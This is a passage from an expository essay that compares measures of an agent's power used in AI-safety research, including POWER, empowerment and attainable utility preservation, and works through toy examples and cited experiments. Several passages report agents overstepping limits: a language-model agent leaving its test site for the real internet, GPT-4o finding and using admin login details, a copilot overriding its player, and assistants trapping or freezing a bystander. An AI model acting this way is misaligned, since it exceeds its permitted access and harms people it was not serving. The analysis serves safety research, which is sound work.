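Turner writes in his thesis that POWER "seems better than" empowerment for quantifying an agent's power. The argument, in an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, is that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. That choice can change the answer completely. Suppose an operator chooses whether a lamp is on or off each odd-numbered day, and a timer turns it off each even-numbered day. From an even-numbered day, the operator has one bit of empowerment looking one day ahead and none looking two days ahead, and the score keeps alternating as the horizon lengthens. POWER avoids this by including every future day and giving later ones less weight.

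Another objection to empowerment is that it can miss control over intermediate states. For example, in each of two towns, an operator chooses on Monday whether the water is treated. In the first town that setting is locked through Tuesday, while in the second the operator can change it on Tuesday. In both towns the water has two possible states each day, so empowerment is one bit for either day. But someone who wants to flush the pipes with untreated water on Monday and drink safe water on Tuesday can do both only in the second town. POWER is higher there because some reward functions favor different settings on the two days.

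Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring the capacity between actions and whole sequences of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an adjusted version of this kind, which counts the entire path. Neither complaint is about stakes, so a version of empowerment that resolved both would still count a lamp pattern and a poisoned water supply equally. POWER would too if every state had the same reward distribution.

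### Which losses does a penalty register?

The choice of goals has practical consequences in *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, the name of Turner's penalty for side effects. An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is the value it could achieve if it pursued that goal from here. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the designer gives the agent its main reward function *R* and a list of auxiliary ones. For each action *a*, the method adds up the changes in attainable utility compared with doing nothing:

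penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|.

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal *i* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent maximises *R* − λ × penalty / scale, where λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale can be, for example, the total attainable utility when the agent does nothing, so that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 1,000 doesn't change the scaled penalty. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also applies when an agent acquires new abilities.

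An action that affects none of the auxiliary goals incurs no penalty. Suppose an AI system runs both the panel and the switch, and its only auxiliary goals are about lamp patterns. It could break the switch while the water was unsafe without being penalized. If its only auxiliary goal were safe water, breaking the switch at that point would reduce the attainable utility to zero, while jamming every lamp would incur no penalty.

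Random goals give the lamps far more weight than the water switch here, although they might seem a neutral compromise. Suppose each auxiliary goal assigns an independent random reward between 0 and 1 to each of the town's 2,048 states. Breaking the switch leaves 1,024 reachable states, so the average best reward falls from 2,048/2,049 to 1,024/1,025, a loss of about 0.0005 a day. Jamming the lamps leaves two reachable states, so the average best reward falls to 2/3, a loss of about 0.333 a day. The average penalty for jamming the decorative lamps is therefore about 680 times that for breaking the water switch.

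Even so, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects in environments much larger than the original ones. The designers hoped that an agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together. An agent that gets itself destroyed can achieve none of its goals, and one that traps a box in a corner can no longer achieve many of them. The town lacks this correlation because the lamps and the water have separate controls, so losing one leaves the other intact.

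The random goal in the later experiments was also less arbitrary than the ones in the town. Turner told AXRP that it came from a program that learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, so it reflected meaningful regularities in what the agent saw. Filan had suggested that auxiliary goals need roughly the right level of description. If we want an agent to leave a room much as it found it, goals about the temperature and pressure of the air are more useful than goals about the position of every molecule. Turner replied that the best goals would have the same form as the one the designers care about, which probably means describing the world in terms of objects. Choosing goals this way brings back some human judgment, though much less than writing a full list of what people value.

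*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method: it has to compute the attainable utility for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will break a safety limit. A better way of choosing λ would not help the town, because λ multiplies the penalties for the lamps and the water by the same amount. To change the ratio between them, the designer has to change the auxiliary goals.

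## When do the two kinds of measure rank situations in opposite ways?

If an agent always picks the best option for the goal at hand, gaining options without losing any can't lower either kind of score. For such an agent, the two kinds of measure can therefore rank two situations in opposite ways only if each situation offers an option the other lacks, as with the panel and the switch.

### When one situation contains the other

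Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its *visit distribution*, which lists how much time the agent will spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. If the water is unsafe today and γ = 0.9, the policy of making it safe tomorrow and leaving it that way gives nine discounted days of safe water. A policy's value under a reward function is the sum of each state's entry multiplied by its reward. The optimal value is the highest such total among the available visit distributions. Adding distributions to the set can raise this maximum but never lower it. This is true for every reward function, so it also holds for any average over reward functions. The lowest total can only stay the same or fall, so the stakes can't shrink either.

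Empowerment is also a maximum, taken over the probabilities an agent could give its actions. The agent can give any extra actions a probability of zero, so gaining them cannot lower its empowerment.

Containment is harder to spot when actions have uncertain results. The sticky water switch fails to make the water safe one time in twenty. A reliable switch has no setting that gives safe water with probability 0.95, but its operator can imitate the sticky switch's "safe" setting by rolling a twenty-sided die and choosing "unsafe" on a one and "safe" otherwise. *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) gives the exact condition for this kind of imitation: the outcome probabilities for each input of the imitated channel must be a weighted average of those for the other channel's inputs.

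Nasser also compares channels using a guessing game. A player learns a randomly drawn message and chooses an input, then a fixed rule turns the output into a guess, and the player wins if the guess matches the message. One channel can imitate another exactly when it gives the player at least as good a chance of winning in every such game. If we treat the message as a goal and the chance of a correct guess as the reward for an outcome, the player's best chance of winning is an average attainable value. So if neither of two situations can imitate the other and their empowerment differs, there is always a list of goals that gives the situation with less empowerment the higher average attainable value.

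Turner and colleagues' theorem uses a looser kind of containment, in which the larger set need only include a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Empowerment can't fall even then, because it doesn't depend on labels, so the panel has at least as much of it as the switch. But a panel that controls only lamps can't give a resident safe water. The larger set is guaranteed to offer at least as much attainable value for every goal only if it includes the very same outcomes as the smaller one.

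Even when one situation includes every option in another, one measure can differ between them while the other stays the same. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an entry in a research competition on preserving human agency, gives the example of someone who offers you a million new ways to make yourself suffer. If you had two options before, your empowerment rises from one bit to about 19.9, but the best you can do for any goal you hold stays the same. The stakes may grow, because some of the new options may be worse than anything you could have done before. No score has fallen, so the measures don't yet rank the two situations in opposite ways. They do when getting the new options means giving up a better one, for instance if a helper can offer either the million ways to suffer or one useful medicine, and chooses by counting options.

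### When a longer menu makes things worse

The guarantee for attainable value fails if people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses from a menu of *k* options, each leading to a different outcome, and sometimes picks the wrong one. They compute their measure, individual power, by raising the person's chance of attaining each goal to a power, adding up the results, and taking the logarithm. If the chances are squared, a long menu can score lower than a shorter one whose options it includes.

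Suppose the person is 101 times as likely to pick the intended option as any other given option. With 100 options, the chance of picking the right one is 101/200, or about 0.51. The squares of these chances, summed over the 100 options, come to about 25.5, so individual power is 4.7 bits. With 1,024 options, the chance drops to about 0.09 and individual power to 3.0 bits. Empowerment rises from 6.6 bits to 10, because its calculation assumes the person can carry out any choice of action without error. Heitzig and Potham show that the best menu size for such a person is about 100. They conclude that an AI system maximising their measure would avoid overwhelming people with options, while one maximising empowerment would offer as many as possible.

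### Useless options against useful ones

The simplest strict reversals involve a choice between many outcomes that nobody wants and a few that somebody does. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* uses a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes around a grid but can't pull them, so a badly placed box may be stuck for good. A human needs help with a box, and the helper can act for only five steps. If the helper pushes the box up into a large room, the human can then move it to eight positions, compared with only two or three if the helper pushes it right into a corridor. The room therefore scores higher on a count of reachable positions, with three bits to the corridor's 1.6 at most. But the human wants the box on a target in the corridor, and it can never get there from the room.

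The same paper warns that someone could inflate a count of reachable states by offering people astronomically many ways to rearrange the grains of sand in a desert. It instead proposes averaging over the goals people might turn out to have. This fixes the Sokoban case only if the average gives extra weight to the targets. If every position had an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the room would score 8/9 and the corridor at most 3/4, so the helper would still push the box the wrong way.

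These examples are objections to a plain count of reachable states, which matches empowerment only when actions have predictable results. The paper also objects that counting gives high scores to chaotic systems, but this is less of a problem for empowerment. Someone who can nudge three stars orbiting one another can bring about a huge number of distant futures without being able to choose among them. Empowerment leaves out differences that the agent can't predict, but it fully counts predictable ones, even those between grains of sand.

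Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a theorem based on this kind of example. In their example, a person stands in a hall with four rooms off it. The person's goal is to enter one of the rooms, and once inside, the person stays there. The hall also has a board of seven on-off toggles that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip one toggle or wait. In advance, a robot chooses either to make the toggles respond and lock the doors, or to open the doors and freeze the toggles.

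With the toggles working, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each step, namely flipping one of the seven toggles or leaving them all alone. Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. Each sequence of choices produces a different history, so there are 8³ = 512 histories and the person's empowerment is

log₂ 512 = 3 log₂ 8 = 9 bits.

The person can't enter any of the rooms, so every goal is unattainable.

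With the doors working, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 histories. Waiting in the hall throughout gives one more. Empowerment is therefore

log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits,

and the person can attain every goal with certainty. A robot that chose the arrangement with the higher empowerment would lock all four doors.

This count uses whole histories, like the version of empowerment that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer. The original version, which counts only final states, gives the same ranking. Three steps are enough to reach any board pattern that differs from the starting one in at most three toggles. There are 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 such patterns, or six bits. With the doors working, the person can end up in the hall or in one of four rooms, for a total of five states, or 2.32 bits.

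For *N* rooms, *m* toggles and *T* steps, the toggles give *T* log₂(*m* + 1) bits and the doors give log₂(*NT* + 1). With four rooms and seven toggles, each extra step multiplies the number of toggle histories by eight but adds four door histories, one for each room the person might enter at that step. After 30 steps, the toggles give 90 bits and the doors about 6.9. Adding toggles also widens the gap. With 1,023 toggles, the toggles give 30 bits in three steps, while the doors still give 3.70. The toggles score higher over any number of steps as long as they outnumber the rooms, and the gap has no upper limit.

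Part of the growth over time comes from the rule that nobody leaves a room after entering it. If the person could move freely among the hall and the four rooms, the doors would give five choices a step, or about seven bits over three steps. The board would still score higher, at nine bits, but both scores would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Adding toggles would widen the gap without limit whether or not people could leave the rooms.

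The theorem also depends on the list of goals including the rooms but not the toggles. Someone who wanted a particular toggle pattern would have a use for the board. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues defend this kind of example by arguing that human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust is. If they are right, most real environments have many features that, like the toggles, are irrelevant to human goals. The theorem proves only that trades of doors for toggles exist, and doesn't show whether an AI system would be in a position to make them.

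### What attaining goals guarantees about empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues nevertheless link the two kinds of measure through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and the history of states that follows. If an observer starts out thinking each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the person's goal, goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. It can't exceed two bits, which is enough to pick out one of four rooms. When the doors work, it is exactly two bits, because the person walks straight into the chosen room. When the doors are locked, it is zero, because a person who keeps trying a locked door produces the same history whichever room they want.

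Goal revelation can't exceed empowerment. A person's goal can affect the world only through their actions, so the history can't contain more information about the goal than the actions convey to later states. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could convey. Because people react to what happens along the way, the proof uses *directed information*, a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of actions on later states.

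Goal revelation has a minimum that depends on how often people attain their goals. The observer can guess that the person wanted whatever they got, and if people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result, gives the minimum number of bits for a given error rate. If a person has two possible goals and would attain either with probability 0.9, the observer errs at most one time in ten, and goal revelation is at least 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with probability 0.1. If success is certain for all four rooms, the minimum is two bits, which is also the maximum. These bounds hold if the goals are equally likely and no history satisfies two of them.

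The full chain, from the floor through goal revelation to empowerment, is therefore 2 ≤ 2 ≤ 3.70 with the doors working and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 9 with the toggles. It rules out one kind of conflict, where a person has very little empowerment but can reliably attain many different goals, because being able to reliably attain any of *N* separate goals requires at least log₂ *N* bits of empowerment. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can reliably attain many goals. The chain also counts goals without regard to their importance, so one bit is enough for complete control over whether the water is safe.

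For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower bound on goal revelation from how often users attain the goal they are pursuing and how often they would attain it by chance. A company could estimate both rates from records of how people use its system, if the records show what each user was trying to do. If there are four goals, users succeed 90 percent of the time and the chance rate is 25 percent, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this bound to monitor how much power users retain, but they advise against training the system on it, because the measure becomes unreliable once the system is rewarded for it.

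Anyone using the floor as a monitor also has to check that users succeed more often than chance. If users never attained their goals and the chance rate were still 25 percent, the floor would be 0.42 bits, because an observer could at least rule out each outcome as the goal of the user who got it.

### Crossed wires

Failure can reveal a goal as clearly as success if each goal consistently produces its own kind of failure. Suppose a device has one button for each of two goals. Each button produces its labelled result 90 percent of the time and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both. An observer learns the user's goal with certainty 90 percent of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

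If someone crosses the wires, a user who still presses the button with the right label gets the wrong result 90 percent of the time and never the right one. An observer who knows about the wiring still learns 0.9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation stays the same under any such scrambling of equally likely goals, while the chance of attaining each scrambled goal can fall to zero. In this example, the floor drops from 0.53 bits to zero.

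Empowerment is also 0.9 bits with either wiring, because crossing the wires only renames the outcomes. The tie would become a reversal if the crossed device were slightly more reliable and produced its wrong results 95 percent of the time, since both empowerment and goal revelation would then rank it above the correctly wired one.

POWER would not change with the fault either, because it assumes that the agent follows the best policy, which with crossed wires is to press the other button. Individual power falls because it uses a model of how the person would really behave. If the user notices the problem and switches buttons, success returns to 90 percent and the score recovers. The conflict here is between measures of what a person could do with perfect knowledge of the controls and measures of what the person would achieve in practice. It arises even when everyone agrees about which outcomes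 matter.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan with pointing out in 2022 that randomly rearranging the keys of an assistive device doesn't change the information between a user's commands and the next state. These three proposed rewarding the device when users' commands are closely related to the situation, assuming that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. Measuring whether people attain their goals doesn't need that assumption, but it needs a model of what they would do for each goal.

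### A test on 50,000 random situations

The toggle board and the crossed wires were built to separate the measures as far as possible. To find out how often the measures disagree in less contrived conditions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses once among eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome is also a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome they want.

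The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states, as it had to. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497 bits, 85 percent as much. The researchers then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of states that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no overall relationship. The researchers ranked states by the floor rather than by individual power, but the two give the same order in these environments.

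| Measures compared | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and individual power | 0.619 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and individual power | 0.581 | 79% | not reported |

Empowerment and individual power put about one pair of states in five in opposite orders. The 57.8 percent agreement on the best state is far above the 2 percent expected from two unrelated measures choosing among 50 states, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate it when they describe it as close to a coin flip. Disagreements about the best state were also usually small. On average, the state with the most goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

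The measures disagree here, even though every outcome is a goal and all goals count equally, because they treat unreliability differently. Suppose one water switch does what the operator wants 80 percent of the time and the opposite 20 percent of the time. Another does what the operator wants half the time and otherwise cuts off the water. The first has 0.28 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.5, because whenever water flows with the second switch, you can tell for certain which setting the operator chose. But the first switch is better for someone who wants safe water, and also for someone who wants unsafe water. If we count safe water, unsafe water and no water as three goals and add up the chances of attaining them, as the simulation did, the first switch also has more individual power, at 0.68 bits against 0.58.

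The simulation's design favours agreement, as its creators acknowledge. Every outcome is relevant to the goals, so there is no equivalent of the toggles, and every action is labelled correctly, so no wires are crossed. Heitzig and Potham had already proved that individual power is at least as large as empowerment under conditions like these, where every outcome is a goal, the person always chooses the most promising action, and individual power adds up the plain chances of success. Both measures are zero when the person's actions make no difference, and both reach log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits when the person can choose any of the five outcomes at will. They must therefore agree at these two extremes and can differ only in between.

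Agreement also fell as the environments grew. With three outcomes and four actions, the average τ between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.863, and with eight outcomes and twelve actions it was 0.700. A real AI system would work in an environment far larger than any of these, and one that also contained irrelevant outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding either irrelevant outcomes or scrambled controls can drive the corresponding agreement to zero, so the rates in the table are better read as a favourable case than as an estimate of how often the measures would agree in practice.

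## Can bits be made to track what matters?

To keep empowerment as a measure of power and still rank control of the town's water above control of its decorative lamps, we have to change what goes into the calculation or show that importance already affects the result. The sensor is the easiest input to change, because empowerment counts only the differences an agent can perceive.

### Choosing what the sensor registers

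Suppose the lamp operator watches the town hall from so far away that they can see only whether any lamp is on. Then 1,023 of the patterns become one outcome, "lit", and the last becomes "unlit", so the panel's score falls from ten bits to one. Salge and colleagues suggest using this effect deliberately. For example, a designer could make a robot concentrate on moving around by calculating its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

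In animals, evolution could determine what the bits are about. Fish that live in permanent darkness tend to lose their eyes, and a species that couldn't detect poisoned water would leave few descendants. We might therefore expect an animal's bits to concern food and predators more than the positions of pebbles.

The experiments on evolved sensors don't test this, because they selected for empowerment itself. Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid with a marker substance that was most concentrated at the centre. A program varied and selected sensor layouts to give the agent the highest empowerment over four steps, with a small penalty for each sensor. At moderate distances, the winning layouts gave the centre's rough position in two dimensions, but further out they gave only its direction. The sensors adapted well to the agent's surroundings, but nothing on the grid could feed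 or harm the agent, so no difference mattered more than any other.

Whichever sensor the designer chooses, merging outcomes cannot rank the water switch above the lamp panel without making the lamps count for nothing, when they should only count for less. The switch can never score more than one bit because it has only two settings. The panel scores zero bits if its patterns all merge into one outcome, one bit if they merge into two and 1.58 bits if they merge into three. The two therefore tie at one bit each under the "lit or unlit" sensor, and the switch ranks first only if all the lamp patterns merge into one outcome.

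Describing the water in more detail doesn't help either. Suppose the town has 10,000 households and the sensor reports on each one's water separately. The switch still makes all the water safe or all of it unsafe, so it still scores one bit. A plumber who controls separate valves for two households can bring about four outcomes and so scores two bits, more than the person who can poison everyone.

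Coarse sensors can even make an agent's measured power differ between positions where its actual power is the same. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with a sensor that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From position 1.5, the sensor reads 1 after a step left and 2 after a step right. From position 1.0, it reads 1 after either step. An agent choosing between left and right therefore appears to have one bit of empowerment at 1.5 and none at 1.0, though it can do the same things at both.

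### Weighting and enlarging outcomes

Mariana Belis and Silviu Guiasu proposed a more direct repair in 1968. Their *weighted entropy* multiplies each term of Shannon's entropy by a weight *w*(*s*):

H*w*(*S*) = −Σ *w*(*s*) *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*).

If both water outcomes have a weight of 100 and every lamp pattern has a weight of 1, the switch can score up to 100 and the panel only 10. The panel would need more than 100 lamps to outscore the switch.

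Weighting each outcome separately can miss the stakes, which depend on the difference between outcomes. Suppose another switch chooses between two equally safe reservoirs. Both outcomes concern the town's drinking water, so this switch also scores 100, though the choice makes nobody better or worse off. Basing the weights on how good each outcome is makes the problem worse. With weights of 100 for safe water and zero for unsafe water, the reservoir switch still scores 100, but the switch between safe and unsafe water scores at most 53.

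Another possibility is to keep ordinary bits but make important differences larger, so that noise hides less of them. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, calculate empowerment for continuous controls by treating the world as a *Gaussian channel*, in which random errors follow a bell curve. Their formula includes a sensor matrix, a table of numbers that picks out the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. A designer could put larger numbers in the table for the parts that matter more. With one control and one reading, the formula becomes

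*E* = ½ log₂(1 + *k*²*P*/*N*),

where *P* is the largest variance the agent's actions can produce in the outcome, *N* is the variance of the noise and *k* is the importance we assign.

Suppose a dial controls a floodgate, and *P*/*N* is 100. With *k* = 1, the dial scores 3.33 bits. If the stakes rise a thousandfold and we set *k* to 1,000, it scores 13.29 bits. Adding ten lamps to the panel would produce about the same increase. Once the signal is much stronger than the noise, doubling the stakes adds only about one bit, so a millionfold rise in stakes adds about as many bits as 20 extra lamps.

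If noise almost hides the signal, scaling has a much larger proportional effect. With *P*/*N* at one in a million, the same thousandfold rise increases the score from less than a millionth of a bit to half a bit. Both results require the noise to stay the same size while the outcome grows. If we multiply the errors by *k* as well, *k*² cancels and we have only changed the units. The designer therefore has to choose the noise level as well as the importance.

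Enlarging the difference between the water switch's two outcomes doesn't raise its score, because two settings can't carry more than one bit. Shrinking the lamps' effects works better. If each lamp produces a hundredth as much variance as the noise, it adds about 0.007 bits and all ten add about 0.07, so the switch ranks first. This is a gradual form of merging in which the lamps still count a little. But trivial options still add up, and about 140 of these faint lamps would outscore the switch.

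### Looking further ahead

Some proponents of empowerment think it needs no weights, provided it is calculated far enough into the future. People have different goals, but health, wealth, knowledge and influence help with nearly all of them. Someone who hopes to found an orchestra in 40 years and someone who hopes to live in Antarctica both benefit from staying alive, learning and saving money. The more distant the goals, the more similar the early steps towards them. Empowerment rewards those steps because they keep many futures open, so over a long horizon it should approximate usefulness for almost any goal.

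If this is right, a safe AI might not need a detailed model of human values, because it could maximise people's empowerment instead. The proponents accept that some values don't fit, most clearly the desire for sex and children.

The argument is partly right about the water switch. Suppose the operator drinks the town's water and, a year from now, could bring about any of 1,000 outcomes if alive but none if dead. The operator's empowerment is then 9.97 bits after choosing safe water and zero after choosing poisoned water. An operator who prefers states with high empowerment will keep the water safe. Salge and colleagues treat a complete loss of empowerment as equivalent to death, so they expect an agent that seeks empowerment to avoid dying.

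But having the switch adds almost nothing to the operator's own score. The operator can bring about 1,001 outcomes, counting death, while a neighbour with safe water and no switch can bring about 1,000. The difference is only 0.0014 bits, while a lamp panel would add ten bits to the neighbour's score. We could rank the switch first by scoring each device on the difference between its operator's later empowerment after the best choice and after the worst. The switch then scores 9.97 bits and the panel scores zero, since no lamp pattern changes what its operator can do later. This ranking is sensible, but the calculation now measures stakes, with later empowerment as the goal.

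Now suppose the operator has a private well. The operator would still lose some options by poisoning the town, because there would be no doctor to visit and nobody to trade with. The operator's bits would reflect those losses, but not the deaths. In Shah and colleagues' model, each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its own control. When they joined two simulated pendulums with a tendon and had each maximise its own empowerment, the pendulums cooperated only if their strengths were similar, and otherwise the stronger one came to dominate.

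Proponents answer that an AI should maximise other people's empowerment instead of its own. The residents' deaths would then count heavily, because each death removes all of someone's future options. This measure would still omit harm that leaves options intact. For example, if a contaminant left everyone in pain but able to do as much as before, no resident's empowerment would change.

The choice of horizon also causes difficulties. Salge and colleagues discuss a maze of 100 squares in which an agent looking five steps ahead has between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment, depending on where it stands. If it looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, everywhere. The measure then no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones, except where something irreversible has happened. A short horizon, however, leaves out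 a pushable box just out of range.

Critics also object that people may have control over the future that they can't use. One critic imagines a person forced to use a machine that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each sequence of actions still leads to a different future, so the person has enormous empowerment, but they have no practical way to choose a good future. People also have reasons to limit their own power, such as wanting others to have some or not wanting a typing error to be catastrophic.

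Many ordinary choices reduce people's options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that a family with a child has fewer places to go on holiday, yet nobody wants an AI assistant to discourage people from having children. This seems to me the main weakness of the long-horizon argument. It explains why people with different goals gather similar resources, but people gather resources to spend them, and they spend them on different things.

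### Do bits predict success in practice?

Even an imperfect measure could be useful if it tracked success closely enough. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this on AI agents that act by reading and writing text. Their method, EELMA, estimates an agent's empowerment from records of its behaviour, without using its goals or rewards.

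EELMA estimates *effective empowerment*, the quantity Myers and colleagues used to train assistants, rather than channel capacity. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state when the agent behaves as it normally does. Leaving out the search for the best action probabilities makes the calculation practical, but it also makes the score depend on the agent's habits. For example, an obviously right option adds nothing to the score of someone who always takes it.

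The method first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar lists. It then learns to score how well a later observation fits the current one, both with and without knowing the agent's action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In two simple games where Song and colleagues could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates and the calculated values had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order.

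They then tested four language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, on WebArena, a set of realistic websites with tasks to complete. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site they found no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices once the agent had found the right pages. When they pooled all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was did worse. Four models are also a small sample on which to base a general rule.

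The failures resemble the lamp panel. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the test site for the real internet in 40 percent of its attempts. It reached many new pages and scored high on empowerment while failing its tasks. In a retail customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and received different error messages. Because these actions had distinguishable effects, the smaller models scored higher than a larger one, although all the models failed almost every task.

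The most encouraging result for safety monitoring came from a website whose administration pages required a login. GPT-4o found the username and password and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones, although the estimator had no information that logging in was important. True mutual information can't be negative, but this approximation can. The result supports the long-horizon argument in one respect, because gaining access to a system usually opens up many further actions, but a password that unlocked a single dangerous command would open up far fewer.

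Song and colleagues expected the correlation partly because of a theorem by Myers and colleagues. The theorem concerns a person who chooses better actions more often, where the number β measures how strongly they favor those actions. If the horizon is long enough and every state is reachable, the person's average reward is at least (*e*/β)√*E*, where *E* is effective empowerment and *e* is about 2.718. But the theorem also assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so it doesn't guarantee this for a town where most people's goals concern the water. Song and colleagues note that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

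### Training assistants to empower people

Other researchers have used empowerment as a training objective for assistants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) first simulates a person trapped by heavy blocks that an assistant can move. When blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment always enabled them to reach their goal, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also always succeeded, in 2.57 steps, when the true goal was one of the two, but its success rate fell to 55 percent when it wasn't. Maximising empowerment was slower, but it didn't depend on having a complete list of goals.

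Du and colleagues then tested a computer copilot with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Channel capacity took too long to compute during play, so they replaced it with the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulations. Unlike bits, variance reflects the size of the difference between outcomes, but only as physical distance. Two landing sites 100 metres apart have a far larger variance than 1,024 sites within a single metre, even though they provide only one bit rather than ten.

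Adding this proxy to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 percent. The copilot also received a reward for landing, and the researchers gave the proxy a weight of only 0.001. When the weight was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which kept more options open even though the player wanted to land.

Myers and colleagues replaced variance with effective empowerment and tested their assistant in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant and a simulated human partner scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method. Effective empowerment has an advantage here because it depends on what the partner does. Ingredients that the partner never touches don't increase it, so the assistant gains nothing by supplying more of them. For the same reason,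 the assistant would ignore a safety switch that its partner always leaves in the same position.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. Their proxy for empowerment is how predictable the programmer's next piece of text is, as estimated by a language model. They trained the assistant to complete the longest stretch that was sufficiently predictable and then stop, leaving the next decision to the programmer. The mathematical link to empowerment is loose, because the entropy of a person's next action is only an upper limit on how much information that action can carry about the future, and the method estimates this entropy from a single example.

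In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred this assistant to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the other model, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. The assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. It is therefore unclear whether people liked being empowered or just being interrupted less. In separate tests with a simulated programmer, the method also beat models trained to make suggestions of fixed or random length, so brevity probably doesn't explain all of its success.

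Ellis and colleagues expect predictable text to be routine and unpredictable text to contain the important decisions. That is often true of code, but a line that deletes a customer's records can be entirely predictable, while the name of a temporary variable can be hard to guess. The assistant would write the deletion and leave the variable name to the programmer. In the town example, it would take over the water switch, which the operator sets to "safe" every day, and leave the lamps alone.

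### When helping one person disempowers another

Even if bits measured one person's power perfectly, an assistant that maximised that person's bits could still harm everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. For comparison, they trained other assistants to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment across 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

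| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no instructions to cause harm, but some blocked the bystander's way with boxes or stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

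Assistants trained on empowerment did less damage than those that inferred goals, and the gap was clear for the two most capable kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop them getting in the user's way. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant trained on it had less reason to intervene. The percentages are weak evidence of how often such damage would occur outside the simulation, since the researchers generated layouts in which boxes hemmed in the user from the start. Their estimates also use another proxy, which treats all of a person's possible first actions as equally likely and has everyone move at random afterwards.

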